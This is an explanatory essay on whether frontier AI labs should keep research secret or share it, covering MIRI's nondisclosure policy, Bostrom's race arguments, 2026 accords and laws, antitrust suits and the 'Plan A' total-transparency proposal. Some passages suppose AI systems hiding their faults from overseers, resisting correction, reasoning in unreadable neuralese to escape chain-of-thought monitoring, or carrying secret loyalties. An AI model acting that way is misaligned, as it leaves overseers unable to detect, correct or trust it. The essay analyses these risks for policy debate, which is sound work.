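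Soares compared the insights MIRI might produce to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, it ought to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. Insights of that kind might lead to advances in capability five or ten years later. Since researchers cannot easily tell in advance which kind they have, Soares favoured waiting to share them, possibly for a very long time.

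He acknowledged that this concern matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capability research. So anyone who now expects AGI within a few years has less reason to keep foundational theory secret, though this argument doesn't apply to a training method that a rival could use next month.

Much of the case for the policy concerned how people think. Researchers who knew that an idea might be dangerous tended to shy away from it before they had worked out its consequences. MIRI's researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group. This is the testimony of MIRI's own staff, including Soares. Secrecy also saved the time they would have spent explaining half-formed ideas. Soares compared MIRI's current work to the notebooks of the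 physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and convince donors that its work deserved support. Other researchers would no longer benefit from its insights as they emerged, and keeping secrets brings social and practical problems of its own. Soares expected these problems to be substantial, and he considered the damage to collaboration with like-minded outsiders a real loss. He also noted that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

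Other developers noticed the policy. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful that an organisation had done this, if only because others could learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing.

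Those consequences are hard to judge. MIRI announced a shift towards policy and public outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader who welcomed the change agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and concluded that people would have to slow capability research instead. Secrecy evidently did not produce a solution in six years, but nobody knows whether openness would have, and outsiders cannot assess results that MIRI never released.

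### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Leading labs now keep far more to themselves than they did in 2018, though often for reasons other than Bostrom's argument that a careful developer should hide its methods to gain time for safety. Google DeepMind did not make that argument when it defended its publication rules, nor did Anthropic when it restricted Mythos.

On LessWrong, the case against openness now depends more on what people could do with AGI once many of them had it. One later commenter argued that self-improving AGI is almost certain to favour attack over defence, so disastrous misuse would follow if very many people controlled such systems. On this view, supporters of open-source AGI are either picturing a weak system that cannot improve itself or are optimistic about defence. The argument applies most directly to finished systems, but it also applies to research findings to the extent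 that they let more people build one.

Another forum user, samuelshadrach, apparently writing in 2025, disputed the idea that a lead would be enough. He ranked a ban on artificial superintelligence first, open-source superintelligence second and closed development last. He attributed the case for closed development to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and thought it assumed that a lead of three months to three years was both necessary and sufficient to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He added that Yudkowsky no longer believed anyone could solve it in three years.

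This objection uses the same arithmetic as Bostrom's example. A nine-month lead is ample if the controls take six months to develop, but nearly useless if they take five years. If they take five years, secrecy changes which developer has to choose between waiting and launching, but it cannot give any of them enough time. DeepSeek's estimate that it was three to six months behind the leaders suggests that even the present degree of secrecy gives them a lead of months, not years. People who expect the safety work to take years therefore have reason to prefer a ban, or a slowdown that binds everyone.

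### Whom secrecy slows down

Secrecy might still help by slowing the whole field, even if it gives nobody a sufficient lead. One LessWrong user defended MIRI and OpenAI on this ground. He conceded that a determined government could probably obtain their findings, but argued that many excellent researchers do not work for governments and would have to do without them, which would make progress on dangerous technology considerably slower.

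The person he was debating, who had spent much of a career around people who try to keep secrets, thought the policy would hurt MIRI's allies most. Interesting information eventually leaks, so an organisation can only influence how fast it spreads. MIRI's allies were scattered across small groups, so ideas would travel among them slowly and unreliably by rumour, and everyone would be unsure what they were allowed to say. MIRI could not solve this by telling the people who needed to know, because it would not know who they all were.

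A large rival, by contrast, can spread a finding through the whole institution once it reaches one employee, perhaps in the internal newsletter. The rival is also better at keeping its own secrets, so the improvements it makes are slow to come back. The critic thought the great advantage of people who worry about AI risk was that they could take up a new idea quickly and build on it. Secrecy would sacrifice that advantage without giving them the resources or discipline of a large institution.

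This is a serious objection to secrecy in a small nonprofit whose natural collaborators work elsewhere. It is weaker against a frontier lab, which employs many of its most useful collaborators and can share findings with them freely. Bostrom's argument is about such a lab, since only a developer near the front has a lead to protect. The lab would still lose the help of outside safety researchers, and the loss matters most if it also withholds the information they need.

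Bostrom himself conceded that if AI dangerous enough to need special controls is still far off, whatever a lab publishes today would probably have spread by the final stage of development anyway. Publishing now would do little to reduce the lab's lead at that stage, and people would benefit from the research sooner. A lab could be open at first and closed later, much as Sutskever proposed.

A lab that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to openness. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share fully in the benefits of AI, even if they lost the race, would have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness could give them that confidence only if they believed it would last. He also noted that closing may be harder than opening, in which case a lab that starts by publishing gives up an option to change policy later that a secretive lab keeps.

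His concession also applies less easily now than when he made it in 2017, because labs could reasonably treat advanced AI as distant at the time. By late 2026 labs were holding back models because of their capabilities, and a rival might use a training method published today in its next system within months.

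## The case for sharing safety work and withholding capability work

A developer that accepts the argument for secrecy can withhold whatever makes AI systems stronger, such as training methods, and still publish its safety methods, the risks it has found and its plans. Anthropic described the withholding part of this policy in 2023, when it wrote that it rarely published capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, according to Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*.

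In Bostrom's example, a lab with a nine-month lead spends six months of it building controls. If the lab then publishes the controls but not its training methods, a rival that arrives later can use them without doing six months of work, so even a developer in a hurry has less reason to skip them. The benefit is smaller when controls depend on the details of a particular system, because the rival would have to redo part of the work.

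### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Bostrom came close to this position. He thought almost any increase in openness would be desirable in the near term, because people would get useful technology sooner. His long-term conclusions, which he called tentative, depend on what a developer shares.

| What a developer shares | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Harmful late in the race, less so early on | Leads shrink, so a careful developer cannot pause |
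| Data | Much the same as science and code | Many data sets suit one application and do little for research, and some contain private information |
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, if not much else leaks out with them | Other developers can control their systems better |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Trust grows, and projects with widely attractive goals gain support |

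The verdict on openness about capabilities is mixed, partly because of how governments might respond. If they can see what AI is able to do, they know when and where to intervene, so they are more likely to nationalise a leading project. Publishing science and code makes nationalisation less likely, because it spreads development across more organisations and countries. Bostrom did not say whether nationalisation would be good, but he thought it might depend on who would otherwise control advanced AI.

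Besides openness about goals and plans, Bostrom suggested giving developers a stake in one another's success, through joint research ventures or by having them own shares in one another. A trusted neutral body could also monitor progress at several organisations and help them coordinate at critical moments.

### What developers gain by sharing

Whether rivals would share safety findings depends on what each gains from doing so. The philosophers Remco Heesen and Michael Strevens have each modelled why scientists share results, and their models can be applied, with some care, to AI developers.

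In Heesen's model, scientists compete to finish a project with several stages. Whoever completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and start on the next stage while the others are still stuck. A scientist who keeps a stage secret risks somebody else publishing it first.

Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a problem with two equally hard stages, each worth half the credit, and one of them has just finished the first stage. If she publishes, she gets 0.5 and has an even chance of the other 0.5, for an average of 0.75. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first and taking all the credit. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and they compete for the second on equal terms, which gives her 0.25 on average. Keeping quiet therefore averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so she should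 publish.

If the second stage instead carries 90% of the credit, publishing brings her 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 and secrecy brings her 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, so she does better by keeping quiet. In this example, secrecy is the better choice once the last stage is worth more than two-thirds of the total. Heesen shows more generally that scientists have an incentive to publish as they go, provided that early stages earn at least as much credit for their difficulty as later ones. AI development probably doesn't meet this condition, because most of the profit and influence should come with the finished system.

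Strevens asked whether self-interested scientists would sign an agreement to share everything. He showed that, in his model, several kinds of sharing raise a group's chance of eventually making a discovery without changing its chance of being first if its rival would also make it.

Suppose lab A has a 60% chance of eventually making a discovery and lab B has a 40% chance, independently, and A would be first in 60% of the cases where both succeed. If they work separately, A wins about 50% of the time, B wins 26%, and nobody makes the discovery in the remaining 24%. If sharing raises their chances of success to 80% and 60%, both are better off, with A winning 61% of the time and B 31%. But if A's findings help B so much that A would now be first in only 30% of the cases where both succeed, A wins only 46% of the time, which is less than if it had not shared.

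The labs in this example gain from sharing because it raises the chance that anyone succeeds. A frontier lab that already expects someone to build very advanced AI gains little from raising that chance and could lose its lead. Strevens's argument therefore gives it hardly any reason to share capability research.

A writer who applied both models to AGI concluded that an agreement to share safety findings could hold, because such findings should rarely change a developer's estimate of who will finish first. Any developer that cares at all about safety would gain from the others' work, and would still withhold its capability research out of self-interest. The writer did not expect developers to share safety findings without an agreement, or to keep to one without enforcement. A developer would be tempted to withhold any safety finding that also helped its rivals build stronger systems.

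A lab that fears its rivals' accidents also has some reason to publish safety work even if it gets nothing back. In the earlier example of five sharers and a secretive sixth developer, the sharers had a problem if the sixth could use what they published. But they should want it to use their safety findings, since a catastrophe there would harm them as well.

However, more communication does not always improve research. In Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, researchers who hear from only a few colleagues sometimes do better than researchers who all hear from one another. Later work suggested that this result depends heavily on the models' assumptions, so it is a reason to check before pooling everything, but not a strong argument against doing so.

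### Findings that serve both purposes

A lab can share safety work and withhold capability work only if it can tell the two apart, and some of the most important findings count as both.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of outputs from a system, and a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the original system to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will like. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. Wasil and colleagues thought ChatGPT's release appeared to have added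 to the hype around AI and the speed of progress.

Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended the work in 2023. He thought it had been a reasonable step towards harder safety problems, and that other techniques could have made chatbots nearly as useful. He also thought that without it, people would have underestimated their models for longer, and progress might have been slower at first but more abrupt later. He may well be right about this method. But nearly any finding, including a pure capability finding, can be defended by claiming that somebody else would soon have managed something similar, so a lab that regularly relied on this argument would withhold very little.

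AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, are a more recent example. Doubts about their reliability and security are among the main obstacles to their use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) therefore calls progress on the problem "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Publishing such progress can also help a rival in the race. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have released a stronger model sooner if a competitor had published a method that kept the model within its tasks.

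If safety problems are delaying a leading lab, a safety finding can change who finishes first, which weakens the case for an agreement to share only safety work. A supporter can reply that this is the right way to speed up, because the stronger model arrives with its fault repaired. That is a good reply if the method does repair the fault. If the method only makes the fault harder to notice, the lab no longer has a reason to be cautious even though the model is still dangerous.

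Wasil and colleagues studied how people in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous knowledge, and recommended that AI labs decide case by case whether to publish each finding. Before publishing, researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks, and a board drawn from the lab's safety and security teams would review the finding. Labs would keep sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they were first, which would give them some of the credit that Heesen's scientists get by publishing.

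A lab that is unsure whether to publish a finding can also show it to selected safety researchers. Wasil and colleagues advised labs to remember that they can always publish later but cannot undo publication. This favours waiting when the board is unsure. Waiting also suits a lab that wants to keep a valuable finding for commercial reasons, and because the reviewers are the lab's own employees, outsiders could not easily tell whether the motive was caution or commercial interest.

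### What labs share in 2026

The main channel for sharing information between American labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead wrote *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for members to exchange information voluntarily. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members tell one another.

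Labs have also cooperated directly, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Felstead wanted labs to go further by reporting accidents and near misses to one another, pooling computing power for safety tests, or building models together solely for evaluations.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of checks:

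- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

None of these layers requires a company to publish anything or tell its rivals what it has found. Sharing is covered by a separate promise to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's audit may be hard to compare with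 another's.

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. These employees took part in a personal capacity, so their involvement does not commit their companies to anything.

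Casper and Mindermann identify "areas of mutual interest", research and information that competitors can share without giving up much. Examples include risk evaluations, risk management standards, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and some ways of verifying that developers keep their commitments. They exclude sensitive intellectual property, and compare this sharing to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety. But aircraft makers also answer to regulators who can ground a plane and to official accident investigators, and frontier labs have little equivalent to either.

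Developers won't necessarily use a safety method just because it has been shared. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They think better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to adopt them. A rival that received OpenAI's monitoring system for free would still need the computing power to run it.

Some disclosure is now required by law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main requirements apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of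 Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters more now that labs are keeping their strongest models for internal use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

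SB 53 comes close to writing the middle position into law. Developers must disclose risks and safety procedures, but they may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Its weakness as a way of sharing is that incident reports go to officials, not to other labs. From 2027 California will publish an anonymized annual summary, which may be too late and too general to stop a lab from repeating another's mistake.

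### When cooperation may break antitrust law

American labs that want to cooperate on safety also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

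Felstead thought that joint testing and incident reports were unlikely to cause serious antitrust trouble. The risk grows if labs also exchange release dates or pricing plans, or if access to an unreleased model lets a competitor work them out. An agreement to pause development carries the most risk, because it looks like a restriction of output. A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, and labs that pause because a law requires it are safe. Felstead was less sure about a scheme in which a shared auditor tells every lab to stop when one lab's model fails a test. A court might apply the rule of reason because the auditor is independent, but one firm's failure would still hold back another firm's products.

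OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two promises together might amount to an illegal agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this was an unlawful agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Nor do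 they object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Because the complaint is about pace, labs that exchange only safety findings are in a stronger legal position, though they still face some legal risk. If several labs shared the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and each then decided to delay a model, a plaintiff could cite the exchange as evidence that they had coordinated.

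Amodei had foreseen the difficulty. His essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

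Felstead had surveyed several remedies the year before. Congress could build on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already requires courts to judge many joint research contracts by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government under the Act can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act does not cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggested a narrow exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger.

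Another precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do the same for information and assistance that help to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. This suits a policy of sharing safety work and withholding capability work, because it would protect the exchange of safety findings without requiring anyone to reveal how to build a stronger system. The drafters would still have to settle what counts as a frontier model risk, and companies could use findings relevant to both safety and capability to pass on commercial information as safety work.

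Regulators could act sooner than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead wanted new ones that explicitly protect AI safety research. The old guidelines protected some collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of a market, a limit that would probably have excluded the leading labs. A lab can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. But neither guidelines nor a favourable reply would stop private parties from suing, and private subscribers brought the case in September.

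## The case for making all frontier research visible

A lab that publishes its safety methods but hides its capability research still asks outsiders to trust its account of what it is building. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small AI forecasting group, thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that trust. He explained his objection to secrecy in the group's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

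### Who would know about a secret AGI

Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically exists inside a lab for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He expected labs to hide AGI for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a government order to stop. Meanwhile, the labs would use it to automate their research and build stronger systems. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding.

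Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. If a redesign would probably let staff monitor the system's thoughts, but would take a long time and produce a weaker system, the leaders could reject it without anyone outside learning that they had the choice.

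A whistleblower might not help. Kokotajlo expected even selfish company leaders to tell the president about the project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak.

He thought the most likely result was a superhuman system that this group wrongly believed to be aligned. Some faults lead a system to stop people from noticing or correcting them, and even one such fault could be catastrophic if the system has wide permissions and is more capable than its makers.

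If the system did work as intended, the danger would come from the people in charge of it. They could instruct it to help them take over the US government, and later the world. Kokotajlo also described a less dramatic temptation, in which leaders who fear prosecution for their earlier reckless decisions ask their AI how to avoid a trial. This is Bostrom's political problem, and it can arise even if these people began with good intentions.

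Kokotajlo once opposed openness, for much the same reasons as Bostrom. He expected it to produce an intense race, won by someone who neglected safety or used AGI to seize power. He changed his mind partly because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a lab announced. He also thought that Chinese spies would probably discover what secrecy kept from the American public, just as Stalin had known more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

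The remedy Kokotajlo proposed in 2025 was much more modest than publishing everything. Once a lab's systems reached certain scores, it would post its best internal results. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model its staff were using, and publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the lab is not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. The same few people would still make the decisions, but Kokotajlo estimated that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into examining the evidence. He said he was not confident in the argument, and even less confident in any particular policy.

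One difficulty is that American labs probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Even if the Chinese government learned little from disclosure, a rival lab in California could learn which line of research was working. Kokotajlo's prediction of secrecy has also been only partly right so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their strongest models for internal use but have told the public that these models exist.

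### What Plan A would open and what it would protect

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors went much further in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario of a policy they call Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down together, which delays superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every way) until 2040. The authors recommend the plan but do not expect governments to follow it. They put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary and transcript of an interview with Kokotajlo. He sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

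Plan A includes total research transparency. Kokotajlo summed this up for Axios' *First look* (2026) as transparency about "everything but the model weights", though a few other things would also stay hidden.

Plan A separates the data centres that serve customers from those where companies train models and run experiments. Customers would keep much the same privacy as now, but dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would be logged more closely. The research centres would be far more open than any frontier lab has ever been. Anyone could see the code, the design of each model, its training records and the reasoning that AI systems write down as they work. The public could also buy computing time in a research centre and run their own experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers.

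Nobody, including the researchers, could look directly at the weights, a model's internal activity, or certain data sets and training settings. The authors would limit the total flow of data out of a research centre to about one megabyte per second to make theft harder. People would bid for a share of this capacity, and whatever they took out would also go into a free public archive.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, claims in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing weights through such a narrow channel would take decades. That seems optimistic, because one megabyte per second is about 31 terabytes a year, and a thief who controlled the whole channel could steal a 10-terabyte model in under four months. The public archive may be the better protection, because the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research in a copy that everyone could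 inspect.

None of this would work if a country could train models somewhere else, so Plan A begins with computer chips. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, and the two governments would make them sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, and Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of these chips. The chips would go to registered sites, where each country could send auditors and install monitoring devices. Alexander expects the devices to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the price of each new data centre would rise by perhaps 0.1–1%.

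### Less reason to race

Plan A argues that AI companies race largely because better algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. If a company had to publish each improvement immediately, it would gain much less from finding one.

Their example is the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before they answer. People can read it and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. A model that reasoned in a form humans cannot read, which researchers call neuralese, might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. Each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If all research were visible, a company would see at once if a rival made a serious attempt, and it could copy anything that worked. Private government audits would not have the same effect, because a company ahead in neuralese could keep its lead and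 would have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

The size of this effect depends on how quickly rivals can use what they see. Suppose an improvement costs $1 billion to discover and earns its owner $200 million a month until rivals catch up. A nine-month head start brings in $1.8 billion, so the research is profitable. If publication cuts the head start to two months, the company earns only $400 million and loses money. It breaks even with a five-month head start. One critic on LessWrong thought the authors had neglected the advantage of moving first, and the critic would be right about an improvement that takes six months to copy.

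Tyler's network could not change incentives in this way, because developers could stay out of it. Plan A would make the secretive sixth developer in the earlier example publish too, so all six could use 60 findings a year and none would have private findings.

Unlike a sharing network, Plan A also includes a slowdown. The two governments would agree on a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Bostrom's lab, which needed six more months to finish its controls, could then stop without losing its place, because its rivals would have to stop as well. If labs published everything without such a ceiling, they would be in the position Bostrom feared, with short leads and nobody able to pause. The case for Plan A therefore does not support a single lab publishing its training methods while the race continues.

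### Seeing a violation and stopping it

The two governments would also have to decide what to forbid. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks full visibility would make this much easier. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the central mechanism of Plan A, in which each side lets the other see its research and they then discuss whether to ban whatever worries them. At present METR has to justify its questions to companies in advance, which makes it hard to find dangers that nobody has thought of.

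If frontier research were visible, people who agreed that a practice was dangerous could check whether a company was doing it, and regulators would not have to define every borderline case. Many companies say they avoid putting too much pressure on a model's chain of thought during training, a promise so vague that outsiders can hardly check it. Cotra argues that if everyone could see the training, technically informed outsiders could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of such a promise. She thinks researchers at competing companies would be especially useful, since they have the expertise and a good reason to complain.

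Plan A adds that visible research would make cheating harder to plan. A company hiding a forbidden training run might guess what a few overworked auditors would check, but it could not guess what thousands of strangers would do with the same records. Those records would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty to its maker or to a government, because anyone could trace how the model acquired its values. This is the plan's main answer to Kokotajlo's fear of a small group taking power. It would fail if the American and Chinese governments conspired to keep a secret from everyone else.

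Someone still has to impose a ban. In *AI 2040*, countries forbid whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a deal, only a way for well-informed governments to exert force. If the United States saw a Chinese lab doing something reckless and China refused to stop it, transparency alone would not settle the dispute.

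Governments may also struggle to recognise a violation, because it is much harder to judge whether an algorithm is an advance than to count chips. A LessWrong commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its model smoother to use. Academics start to think the model has become cleverer, although its test scores have barely changed, and suspect that the paper leaves out something important. Meanwhile, the American regulator is also dealing with complaints about a biased European model, a persuasive Brazilian one and an offshore data centre that harms fish. Open access to the company's code and training records would answer some of the academics' questions, but officials would still need to decide which complaints deserved their attention.

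### Four degrees of secrecy

Plan A compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers and their computers would be inside a guarded area with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would send out redacted reports, and the researchers could go home. Secured algorithms would require the researchers and auditors to stay on site and send no information out, so everyone else would have to trust the auditors' judgement. A shutdown would ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power.

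| Option | New training runs | Secrecy of algorithms | Public debate about safety | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Yes | None against a determined state | Very well informed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Partial, depending on what the auditors remove | Depends on what the auditors remove | About 47% |
| Secured algorithms | Yes | Possibly strong | Uninformed | About 14% |
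| Shutdown | No | No new algorithms to protect | No new systems to debate | No estimate |

The leak figures are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of large data sets that would stay hidden, and the figure for filtered transparency is well above zero because researchers can remember an algorithm and tell somebody about it. If the guesses are right, a secret project would learn about 43% more under total transparency than under filtered transparency, and nearly five times as much under total transparency as it would if the algorithms were secured.

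The choice between the first two rows depends on which failure seems worse. Someone who mainly fears secret projects should accept more secrecy. The authors are more afraid that governments will regulate badly, because the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. They therefore prefer to let everyone examine the safety cases, even though more algorithms will leak.

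Supporters of full visibility concede that it could discourage some useful research. A company that tests its own model for bad behaviour may find something embarrassing, and under total transparency it could not share the result only with auditors. It might therefore prefer tests it expects to pass.

A shutdown avoids most of these problems because inspectors could enforce it by checking where the chips are, without seeing any algorithms. MIRI, which used to keep its own research secret, now favours a policy of this kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe systems.

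Alexander explains why Plan A continues AI development instead of shutting it down. Arms control agreements can fail. The START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If this agreement collapsed before anybody had solved alignment, the race would resume, so he thinks it should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Plan A would use the time to build AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them under close guard and set them to work on alignment. Someone who thinks such systems are already too dangerous to build will prefer the shutdown, however visible the research is.

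### Covert projects and better algorithms

The people who made this proposal worry most that a government could hide some chips and use the published algorithms to build superintelligence in secret. They argue that it would have too little computing power. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them in AI research, so open research has about 200 times as many chips as the hidden project. Alexander reports their calculation that the project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

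A commenter on LessWrong found this baffling, because the open projects are only about a year from superintelligence when the slowdown begins, and the secret one has access to nearly all their research. The authors' answer depends on how much computing power progress requires. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

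Regulators would also try to reduce the amount of research worth copying. They would steer companies towards improving models with more chips rather than new algorithms. Where algorithms did improve, regulators would favour improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks.

This does not help if somebody discovers an algorithm efficient enough to make large data centres unnecessary. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects roughly this kind of new approach to AI, and thinks tens of thousands of groups and individuals could then train a superintelligence from scratch. A LessWrong critic who shares his worry wants governments to restrict the research itself, with security clearances and criminal penalties like those for nuclear secrets. The critic thinks the main benefit of secrecy is that it slows research, and that publishing every idea would remove that benefit.

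*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden leaps that work with far less computing power have been rare, and that Plan A gives no particular reason to expect more of them. The second claim is doubtful, because by the mid-2030s the scenario contains enormous numbers of AI systems as good as the best human experts, and so many capable researchers might well make discoveries that we have not. Plan A would confine AI systems that do AI research to the open data centres, so people might notice such a discovery early. But under total transparency, everyone else would learn of it at nearly the same time.

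Secrecy might not make that moment safe either. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's labs and published nothing, both governments would still learn the algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Kokotajlo objected that a ban on discussing research would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter limits if governments became willing to impose them and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

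Publication also fits poorly with another principle of Plan A, that governments should be able to undo progress if the agreement fails. 80,000 Hours describes how each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres, or how the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an enemy could destroy the machines without killing anyone. These measures would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the agreement, but researchers would still know ten years of published algorithms, so a new race would start from a more advanced position than the old one. People could also apply the published methods to models whose weights are already public.

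### What the companies and the United States would give up

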